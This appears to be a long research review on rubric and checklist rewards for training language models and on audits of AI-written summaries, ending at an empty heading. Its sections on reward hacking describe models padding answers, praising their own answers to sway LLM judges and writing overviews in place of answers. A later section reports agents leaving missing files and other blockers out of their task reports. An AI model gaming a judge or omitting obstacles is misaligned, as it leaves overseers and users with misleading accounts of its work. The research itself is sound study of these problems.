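One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. Using the formula and recommending 150 are both essential criteria. An answer that used the formula but recommended the full 780 could still earn 2.0 of 5.3 points, a score of 0.38, for the formula and other correct details. Under the instructions for writing the criteria, an answer that misses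 an essential criterion is invalid, but its total drops by only one point.

### Criteria compared with a single overall rating

For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, without any criteria. The best version trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than these models, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test that uses physicians' criteria to mark answers in clinical conversations. It scored up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test.

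A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, helps to explain the gain.

| What the judge could consult | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| a reference answer | 31.7% |
| criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the top and bottom rows. A rubric may therefore help more by telling the judge what a good answer contains than by dividing that content into criteria.

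The weights seem to have mattered less than the range of criteria. In a related test, models trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9%, while those trained on the full list scored 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

HealthBench marks answers against written criteria, so it may favour models trained on such criteria. This is less of a concern with the science test. Neither experiment included a reward model trained on human preferences, so the results show that criteria improve an LLM judge's ratings, but not that criteria work better than human comparisons.

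### One list for every question

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four criteria for every question: the answer is correct, covers all essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. These did worse than criteria written for each question. They concluded that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the common mistakes in answering it. A judge given "covers all essential parts" still has to work out that the answer about bicarbonate should recommend a partial dose.

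ISO's instruction to state the main findings poses the same difficulty for readers. A reporting checklist such as CONSORT covers all randomized trials but is more specific, because it lists items to report, such as harms and funding. Gunjal and colleagues did not test a list written for one kind of document, so their result is stronger evidence against very general criteria than against checklists like CONSORT.

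### Checklists compared with reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, directly compared checklists with learned rewards. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail, writing each as a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100.

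The larger model then scored pairs of new answers on every question. A short program also checked mechanical requirements, such as including a certain word. Training made the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring one in each pair.

To compare rewards, the researchers changed how they chose the better answer while keeping the instructions and training method the same. Two runs used existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Another used the same larger model as a judge, without a checklist. The first three tests in the table measure how well answers follow explicit requirements. In the last two, an LLM judge chooses between the model's answer and one from a version of GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

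| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the model on all five tests. But Skywork did better on both tests of overall preference, leading by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for length halves that lead. Each kind of reward did best on the tests that most resembled it, so the results don't fully support the paper's title.

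The judge without a checklist made the model worse on every test, which suggests that the gains came from the lists and not merely from the larger model's knowledge. In one example, the user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0.

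A score that predicts people's preferences well can still train a model to overlook part of a request. The result most relevant to omissions comes from the part of FollowBench that tests requirements about content, such as an instruction to also consider inflation. Training on the checklist raised the share of answers that met all of these requirements from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training on Skywork's scores lowered it to 52.8%. Yet Skywork was better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. It was right on 89.9% of a set of difficult chat examples, compared with 80.7% for the checklist.

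### How models game a rubric

In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They then added a maximum-weight requirement to every list that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite another trick, in which a model praises its own answer. A sentence saying that the following advice is highly relevant can lead an LLM judge to rate the advice as highly relevant.

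Padding is a more general problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges, given no rubric, rate a model's answers from before and after it was trained on one. All three rated the later answers as more complete but worse in factual correctness, conciseness, relevance, safety and overall quality. This was partly because the judge used in training gave full credit for criteria that an answer only partly met.

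Even a perfectly accurate judge would not have solved the problem, because most criteria reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used collection, are of this type, and only about 9% require something to be absent, so an extra sentence may raise an answer's score and will rarely lower it. The larger reward model in OpenAI's 2020 experiments also favoured longer summaries, but it had learned to do so from examples. With written criteria, the incentive is in the rules themselves, so a reader can find it before training begins.

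### Charging for unnecessary sentences

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 12,500 medical prompts and rewarded it only for covering the criteria. The model padded its answers until they were nearly four times as long. Another model, comparing them with the original model's answers without a rubric, preferred the new answers 3.1% of the time.

Their remedy, called FORK, adds a measure of precision:

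1. A judge divides the answer into sentences and ignores greetings and headings.
2. For each criterion, it marks the sentences that help to meet it. Each criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally.
3. A program adds up each sentence's credits. The judge sets a threshold, and any sentence below it counts as unnecessary.
4. The judge separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.
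5. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with coverage, C:

reward = (1 + β²)·P·C / (β²·P + C)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low. A larger β gives more weight to coverage.

As an invented example, suppose three equally weighted criteria require a summary of the flea post to convey that the usual treatments failed, that Comfortis worked and that the owner fears harm.

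| Sentence in the summary | Treatments failed | Comfortis worked | Fear of harm | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline and Advantage have failed. | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| The dogs still had fleas after both. | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Comfortis has worked, but the owner fears severe reactions. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fleas are a nuisance. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The summary meets every criterion, so its coverage is 1. With a threshold of 1, only the third sentence counts as necessary, so precision is 0.25 and the reward is 0.4. Deleting the second and fourth sentences gives the first full credit and raises the reward to 1. A reward for coverage alone would be 1 for both versions, so training on it would not favor the shorter one.

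Ryu and colleagues compared several rewards on their medical test set. All figures except length are percentages, and the last column shows the share of comparisons won against the original model.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
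| overall preference of an LLM judge | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and correct. They hardly helped, probably because each was only one criterion among many, whereas FORK penalizes every unnecessary sentence. Padding was milder on scientific questions, where answers from coverage training won 38.6% of comparisons and answers from FORK won 61.5%.

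The preference reward in the table did nearly as well as FORK in head-to-head comparisons. It came from a judge whose instructions named coverage, necessity and correctness, so it combined the two approaches. When the final comparison used different instructions, the preference reward was slightly ahead of FORK on HealthBench, with 89.4% against 88.6%. FORK had a clearer advantage in how many of the criteria its answers covered.

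It is hard to judge whether a sentence is necessary. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge that Ryu and colleagues used for training scored only 0.53 against the majority judgment of three stronger models. FORK's definition of necessity also makes gaps in the rubric more harmful. If a rubric omits a useful fact, a coverage reward gives no credit for it, but FORK treats a sentence that conveys only that fact as unnecessary. Without a criterion about harm, for example, FORK would encourage a model to delete a separate sentence about severe reactions to Comfortis.

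### Equal totals for different answers

Adding up points can give two answers the same reward even though they met different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address this with a method from educational testing. They treat each criterion as an exam question and estimate the quality, z, of the answer from the whole pattern of marks. The chance that an answer meets criterion j is:

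P(met) = Φ(a·(z − b))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z = b. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new marks during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits the marks, under the prior assumption that most answers are close to average.

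Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1. One answer misses only the hardest criterion and another misses only the easiest, so each would earn two thirds of the points if the criteria counted equally. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the method gives the first answer about 0.34 and the second about 0.25. The second scores lower because a good answer would seldom miss the easy criterion.

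On one base model, this reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with adding up points. On two other models, the difference was negligible (−0.2 and +0.1). Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so even the larger gain could partly reflect chance.

The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of marking the judge has to do. It can estimate which criteria would be most informative about an answer and have the judge mark only those. When the judge marked half the criteria, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of a model trained with all the criteria marked and the marks simply added up.

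A criterion's discrimination does not measure its importance to a reader. A warning about side effects could be vital but reveal little about the rest of a summary. The method also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as one underlying quality rises. In a summary, fuller coverage can conflict with brevity, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several measures of quality for rubrics with such trade-offs. The resulting reward is also harder to audit than a sum of marks, because checking it requires the network's estimates as well as the marks.

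### Criteria taken from comparisons

Preferences can reflect qualities that nobody thought to write down, so several researchers have tried to turn comparisons into criteria. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, start with pairs of answers whose preferred answer is known. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that would explain the choice. A judge applies them, and if it doesn't pick the preferred answer, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. Finally, a program selects a varied set of criteria and discards near-duplicates.

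After 70 pairs, the set contained about 60 criteria, and new ones added almost nothing. With these criteria, a judge with 8 billion parameters chose the right answer 80.9% of the time on RewardBench2, a test of preference judgements, up from 74.4% without them. A reward model of similar size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%, and the strongest reward model tested scored 86.5%. Apparently, much but not all of what the reward models had learned could be put into words.

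Instructions that experts had written for judges raised the same judge's score to 78.9%, so the experts had already anticipated most of what the 70 pairs revealed. The learned list also applied to every prompt, but it didn't fail as Gunjal and colleagues' four generic criteria had. This may be because it was more detailed, or because the judge used it to compare two answers, which requires less knowledge of what a complete answer would contain.

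Xie and colleagues also trained a model on these judgements. On Arena-Hard, with scores adjusted for style, it scored 57.0%, compared with 50.3% for Skywork and 48.4% for Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists. Without the adjustment, Skywork scored slightly higher, at 55.1% to 54.2%. The figures for Skywork and the checklists come from the earlier paper, so differences in testing could explain some of the gap.

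*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to image generation and editing. Its criteria raised three judges' agreement with people's choices by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. At each step, a model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and adds about eight criteria. The original rubrics were already detailed, with about 10 human-written criteria for each general prompt and 18 for each expert prompt.

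Even so, the additions raised the share of comparisons won against the original model from 62.2% with the human-written rubrics to 68.2% on general prompts, and from 51.8% to as much as 61.0% on expert prompts. Scores on the people's own criteria also rose by about two percentage points, so the new criteria did not displace the old ones. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after adjusting for length, so longer answers may explain much of that gain.

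The added criteria suggest what the people who wrote the original criteria had missed. Common themes were whether someone could reproduce the reasoning, whether advice would work in practice, whether evidence supported the claims and how the answer handled uncertainty. Others penalized attempts to game the rubric. For a question about making a chemical, people had listed the reactions, hazards and likely errors. An added criterion penalized switching languages partway through the answer, which a person writing criteria beforehand would be unlikely to expect.

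Written criteria also make some mistakes easy to spot. Rezaei and colleagues print one set of additions for the chemistry question that is about protecting human neurons and evidently belongs to a different question. This may be only a printing error, but a similar mix-up inside a reward model's weights would be very hard to find.

Seeing faulty answers probably helps anyone who drafts criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues' model wrote better checklists when it read answers of varying quality than when it read only the instruction. Models trained with the better checklists scored 75.3% on FollowBench, compared with 72.8% for those trained with the others. CONSORT's developers likewise drew on research into what abstracts had left out. Using more than one author is another precaution. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), models from different developers contribute to each rubric, so that one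 model's omission is less likely to reach the final list.

These methods don't reliably prevent padding, however, because new criteria can also reward longer answers. When Ryu and colleagues tried OnlineRubrics on their medical prompts, the answers still grew to 3.6 times the original length and won only 10.6% of comparisons.

### The closest experiments to summarization

For Reddit summaries, He and colleagues gave their LLM judges the same definition of coverage for every post. It resembles the generic list that did worst among Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics. A separate list for the flea post could require the summary to say that Comfortis worked.

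The nearest experiment with specific criteria concerns clinical notes, which condense a conversation between doctor and patient. According to Ryu and colleagues, Jhaveri and others trained models in 2025 with a reward that combined how many of the note's claims the conversation supported with how many of the conversation's claims the note included.

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) describes a similar pair of scores for summaries in general. Coverage measures how fully the summary covers the document's key facts, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that convey a key fact. Neither measures accuracy, which needs a separate check against the document.

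By contrast, a list that checks only accuracy does not penalize omissions. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes instructions for writing ten checks on whether a summary agrees with a conversation or meeting. Under these instructions, "leaving information out is fine", so a single true sentence about a two-hour meeting could pass all ten.

Rubrics suit summaries better than open-ended answers in two ways. The judge has the source and can check each claim against it, whereas a judge of medical answers often has to rely on its own knowledge. A length limit also discourages padding, because every unnecessary sentence takes space from something the rubric rewards. Neither advantage ensures that the rubric names the right facts. In the experiments on medical questions, a reference answer helped the model choose them, but a new document usually has no reference summary.

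## Deployed AI summaries checked against professional criteria

Some professions had worked out what their summaries should contain before language models could write them. Researchers in law and medicine have used such criteria to check models that people can buy or download. In science and news, researchers have looked for faults that those professions warn their members about. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the rates below may not describe current products.

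### Court cases and the Clearinghouse checklist

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse website collects documents from civil rights lawsuits and publishes summaries of the cases. Legal experts write the summaries under strict guidelines and spend one to four hours on each. *Multi-LexSum* (2022) lists 16 facts for them to check as they write, including the filing date, the judge's name, the remedy sought and how long any court decree lasted. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) has a fuller checklist of 26 items, which a legal researcher helped develop.

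*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used the 26 items to score 12 models on 100 Clearinghouse cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. The cases ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the models' prompt defined every item. An LLM judge extracted the information for each item from the model's summary and the expert's, then compared the two. Items with a single value, such as the filing date, earned 1 point for a match, half a point if one version contained the other, and nothing otherwise. Items with several values, such as the parties, could earn partial credit.

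The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, conveyed 55.3% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries, and 66.6% of the checklist information it gave matched the experts'. For 10 of the 12 models, the second figure was at least 10 percentage points higher than the first, and Dou and colleagues conclude that the models omitted information more often than they invented it. They are probably right, but the second figure counts a correct detail as a mismatch if the expert chose to leave it out, so the share of false statements in Gemini's summaries could be far below a third.

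Gemini did best on items with one short answer. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date and 0.80 on the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three items about settlements. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these low scores rest on few examples. They still matter because a summary that leaves out a settlement doesn't tell readers how the case ended.

Length probably explains some of the omissions. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote between 500 and 800. Dou and colleagues also had smaller open models read the documents in pieces of 16,000 tokens and update their answer for each checklist item after each piece. Their coverage was 28.2 points higher than the average for summaries by the top five commercial models, so even weaker models could find information that the summaries left out. But the smaller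 models were filling in a list and did not have to fit everything into a readable summary, and they tended to carry wrong values from one piece to the next.

In 78% of cases, the experts' summaries also included facts that were not on the checklist, about seven on average, such as the fact that a case had closed. The checklist's 26 items did not cover everything the experts thought worth including, even in a field with an established service. The models seldom chose the same additional facts as the experts. GPT-4.1 had the highest overlap score, 17.3 out of 100.

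To check the LLM judges, people spent 160 hours doing the same tasks by hand. The best judge agreed with them on only 74% of the single-value comparisons, so the scores are rough. The judges' mistakes are less likely to explain the gap between the two percentages, because wrongly rejecting a match lowers both.

### Omissions and inventions in clinical notes

Medical researchers often count omissions separately from statements that the patient's record doesn't support. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, a 2024 preprint, reviewers compared GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits with the physicians' original notes:

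- 47% of the summaries omitted clinically relevant information.
- 42% contained an invented statement.
- 10% contained an inaccuracy.
- 33% had none of these faults.

Most of the inventions either concerned details that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect patients' identities or were instructions about follow-up care or when to return. The first kind is partly a product of the test, since a working hospital system would see the full note. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which appears to be the 2025 journal version, adds that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A count of faulty summaries doesn't measure harm, because a summary missing an allergy and one missing a minor detail count the same.

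A later audit, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), compared a model's omissions with those of physicians. It found six cases of omission and one of invention in 50 drafts from a system for writing discharge notes. For each omission, the researchers checked the notes that six physicians had written without the system. In 21 of those 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item.

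The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were not critical to safety. They may be right, but a profession can also share a bad habit, as when surgical authors never named their funders. Checking the notes against a list of what a discharge note must contain would be a better test than counting the physicians who left something out.

The only fabrication in the draft was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who edited the draft, only the least experienced left the fabrication in.

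*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) compared physicians' and a model's versions of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited both to meet a written quality standard. The model's versions were 25% longer but needed over 20% less editing. Senior physicians then rated the model's edited versions as more complete, but about one point worse on a ten-point scale for false or garbled statements. Most of these errors were minor, but they remained after the residents' editing.

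These three audits used different systems and definitions, so the fall from 47 omissions in 100 summaries to six in 50 is not evidence of a trend. A shared classification would make such comparisons easier. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026), about summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, offers one. Clinicians defined a rubric of fields that a summary should cover, and each failure belongs to one of three types:

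- **omission:** the patient's record has the information and the summary doesn't
- **unsupported assertion:** the summary states a fact that is absent from the record
- **contradiction:** both cover the same item and they conflict

An LLM judge applied the rubric to both the clinicians' and the model's summaries, with 360 pairs of marks for each patient. Every mark refers to a named field, so the scores are easier to audit and the judge can check specific fields for gaps.

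### Conclusions broader than the study

A summary can keep the main finding and drop the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They chose the abstracts and articles from leading journals in science and medicine, and counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of three things:

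- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it left out a limit that the original had placed on its conclusion. They did not check whether the broader claim was true.

One source text concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide an "effective and safe" option for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the body mass index result, and its safety claim went beyond the stated conclusion. It would have kept most of the omitted details if it had followed ISO 214's rule that an abstract should indicate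 the range over which a finding is valid.

Peters and Chin-Yee gave the models three prompts: a simple request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a generalized conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had such a conclusion. The researchers tested the last four models in March 2025 and began work on the first two in 2024.

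| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The request also didn't specify anything a summary should keep. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a much more specific rule, that developers have their systems ask for scientific results in the past tense.

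The tense criterion is open to objection. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery counted as an overgeneralization, though many careful writers would do the same. In its 2021 instructions for summaries of novels, OpenAI even told labelers to prefer the present tense. Added recommendations, which could do more damage, were rare. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized 200 abstracts with the simple prompt, 51 summaries introduced an unquantified claim about a category, 41 moved a result into the present tense, and five added a recommendation. A single summary could do more than one of these.

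Professional summaries of the same studies give a fairer comparison, since their writers also had to shorten and simplify. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee used summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to have a generalized conclusion. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (interval 3.06 to 7.70). That is a large difference, though smaller than "nearly five times more likely" suggests. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had generalized, the same odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

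### Journalists' ratings of answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

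- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim
- a clear distinction between opinion and fact
- editorialization, meaning added words that imply a view not found in the source
- context, meaning enough information for a non-expert to get a complete answer that doesn't mislead

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some problem in 81%. Significant problems were most common in sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. Accuracy varied much less between assistants, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

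Some errors were small changes of wording. A Spanish source described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "preparation", which ChatGPT changed to "experience". Others were contradictions, as when Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

Fewer answers had significant problems with context, the criterion closest to omission, than with accuracy, which is the reverse of the pattern in the legal summaries. This may be partly because the legal judge had 26 items to look for, while the journalists had to work out for themselves what an answer lacked. Controlled studies suggest that raters miss a lot this way, so the 14% figure for context could well be an undercount.

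One BBC journalist wrote that the assistants filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would explain the limits of what is known. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The journalist's complaint resembles Cochrane's rule about trials that don't mention harms.

The rates warrant caution for three reasons. Assistants had to find sources as well as condense them, so the task was not only summarization. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than it is in ordinary use. The judges also worked for organizations with a stake in the result. The EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity when it published the findings.

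The assistants had improved since the BBC's first round of tests in December 2024. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13%. The first round used paid versions of some products and the second used free versions, so the change may not be entirely due to better products. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It also published a toolkit that classifies the errors, with separate entries for faults such as an over-confident tone.

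### What models leave out when they report their own work

A language model working as an agent carries out a task and then summarizes what it did. The person who set the task may read only the summary. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's invoices, but the December file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven months and replies, "The invoices come to £84,000." The sum may be correct, but the reader will take it for the whole year's total.

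OpenAI tested for omissions like this before it released two models in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, citing the system card, OpenAI's published record of its safety tests. Newer, more capable models therefore don't necessarily omit less.

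The developer was testing its own products and had no profession's rules to apply. The omission is still unusually easy to check, because anyone who removes a file before the agent starts knows exactly what the agent's report should mention and doesn't have to judge which of many facts was the most important.

OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. By contrast, the request for accuracy made scientific summaries worse. The Codex instructions probably named obstacles directly, which would have given the model something specific to report, unlike "do not introduce any inaccuracies." The models and tasks also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

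The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", a name that implies an intention to mislead. An agent might also leave out an obstacle because it treats it as too minor to report. The reader is equally misinformed either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to choose the right remedy.

### Why an audit cannot trace an omission to preference training

Preference training is a plausible cause of these faults. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers, which would teach models to leave out qualifications. As possible evidence, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI was still offering as a preview, generalized less than most of the other new models. They reason that a model still in development may have had less of this training. But we can't tell from its preview status how much it had, and it differed from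 the other models in many other ways.

The same audits contain several rival explanations:

- **Settings.** Temperature controls how random a model's wording is. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, although changing this setting leaves a model's training untouched.
- **Missing input.** When a case was too long for a model, Dou and colleagues cut the end of each document. Settlements usually come late in the record, so the cuts may have removed some of them. This cannot explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores, since it had room for every case.
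- **Choice of sources.** Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford" on the strength of a BBC article from 2006. A faithful summary of the wrong article is still a bad answer.
- **Imitation.** Scientists often overgeneralize in their own papers, and physicians leave things out of their notes. A model could pick up both habits from human writing before anyone compared two of its outputs.

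An auditor who compares an old product with a new one can't tell which change caused a difference in the summaries, because the developer may have changed the training data, the hidden instructions and the usual answer length at the same time. The auditor also can't assume that the reward came entirely from human preferences, since developers also train on written criteria.

To isolate the effect of preference training, a researcher would need copies of one model from before and after that training. Both copies would summarize the same documents with the same prompt, length limit and temperature, and the researcher would score the summaries on the same checklist. A third copy, trained for equally long on a reward computed from written criteria, would show whether any increase in omissions came from the preferences or from further training of any kind. Outside auditors usually don't have access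 to such copies, though developers do.

OpenAI's 2020 experiments on Reddit posts came close to the first half of this design, and training on human feedback raised the coverage ratings. The labelers had no checklist and may have missed some omissions, but the result is a reason not to assume that preference training must have caused an omission in a finished product.

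## What explicit norms add to alignment

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations they did not foresee. An outside auditor can rarely tell which part of a model's training caused an omission in its summaries. But if the developer has published a rule against the omission, the auditor can at least show that the model broke it. Critics of written rules reply that no one can write a rule for every situation and that people disagree about what a rule's words cover. A model may also learn to please whoever applies the rule instead of following it.

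### Marks and votes for the same two summaries

Suppose researchers randomly assign 400 adults with frequent migraines to an invented drug, velatrine, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the drug have 1.5 fewer headache days a month than patients on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.2. Dizziness leads 12% of the drug group to stop treatment, compared with 3% of the placebo group. One model writes Summary A:

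> In a randomized trial of 400 adults with frequent migraines, 12 weeks of velatrine reduced headaches by 1.5 days a month compared with placebo (95% CI 0.8 to 2.2). Velatrine may help prevent migraines.

Another model writes Summary B:

> Adults with frequent migraines who took velatrine for 12 weeks had 1.5 fewer headache days a month than those who did not. Dizziness made 12% of them stop, compared with 3% of the others. Velatrine may help people who can tolerate it.

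A judge marks both summaries on six criteria.

| Criterion: the summary... | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| identifies a randomized comparison with placebo | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| describes the patients and the length of treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gives the effect on headache days | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| gives the confidence interval | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| reports the harms | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| draws no conclusion stronger than the results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
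| **Score** | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 |

Anyone with the marks and the weights can work out that A wins. They can also see A's one failure, reread the summary to confirm it, and ask whether a summary that leaves out the dizziness should have won. If harms had a weight of 5, B would win by 10/14 to 9/14. The developer could also make harms compulsory, which would disqualify A whatever its other marks.

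An auditor who has only the record "A preferred to B" cannot recover the marks each summary received, even knowing that the labeler used exactly this rubric. With six criteria, each summary could have any of 2⁶ = 64 patterns of marks, which makes 4,096 combinations for the pair. A wins in 1,835 of them, and the record is consistent with them all. A omits the harms in 584 of these and reports them in the other 1,251.

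A's total score would narrow this down but not settle it, because six patterns of marks add up to 9 points out of 12. In one of them, the summary omits the harms, and in another, it omits whether the drug worked.

To find out how often a model leaves out harms, an auditor who has the marks can count the zeros in one row, while one who has only the votes must read the summaries. That extra work grows with the number of summaries.

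Large collections of votes can still reveal what labelers care about. If the same summaries were also marked on whether they report the harms, a statistician could estimate how much doing so raised a summary's chance of winning. Xie and colleagues at Alibaba and Ant Group, who derived criteria from 70 preference pairs, also defined three measurements for each criterion: how often it favours one answer over the other, how often that answer is the better one, and how much the judge's accuracy falls without it. A developer could use these to find out whether a harms criterion made any difference. A reward model has no separate harms criterion to remove and test.

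As with the flea rubric, readers can't tell from the marks that a criterion is missing. Without the row for harms, A would score 9/9 and B 5/9.

Marks on individual criteria can also be wrong without changing which answer wins. The other Xie and colleagues, who tested small language models as judges, had people check 600 criterion marks by GPT-4o. The people agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the marks, weighted by importance, and on the better answer in 96% of 50 pairs. The gap between the two figures may be partly chance because there were so few pairs. But some mistaken marks evidently did not change the winner, so an audit that checked only the winners would have missed them.

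### Rewards as incomplete contracts

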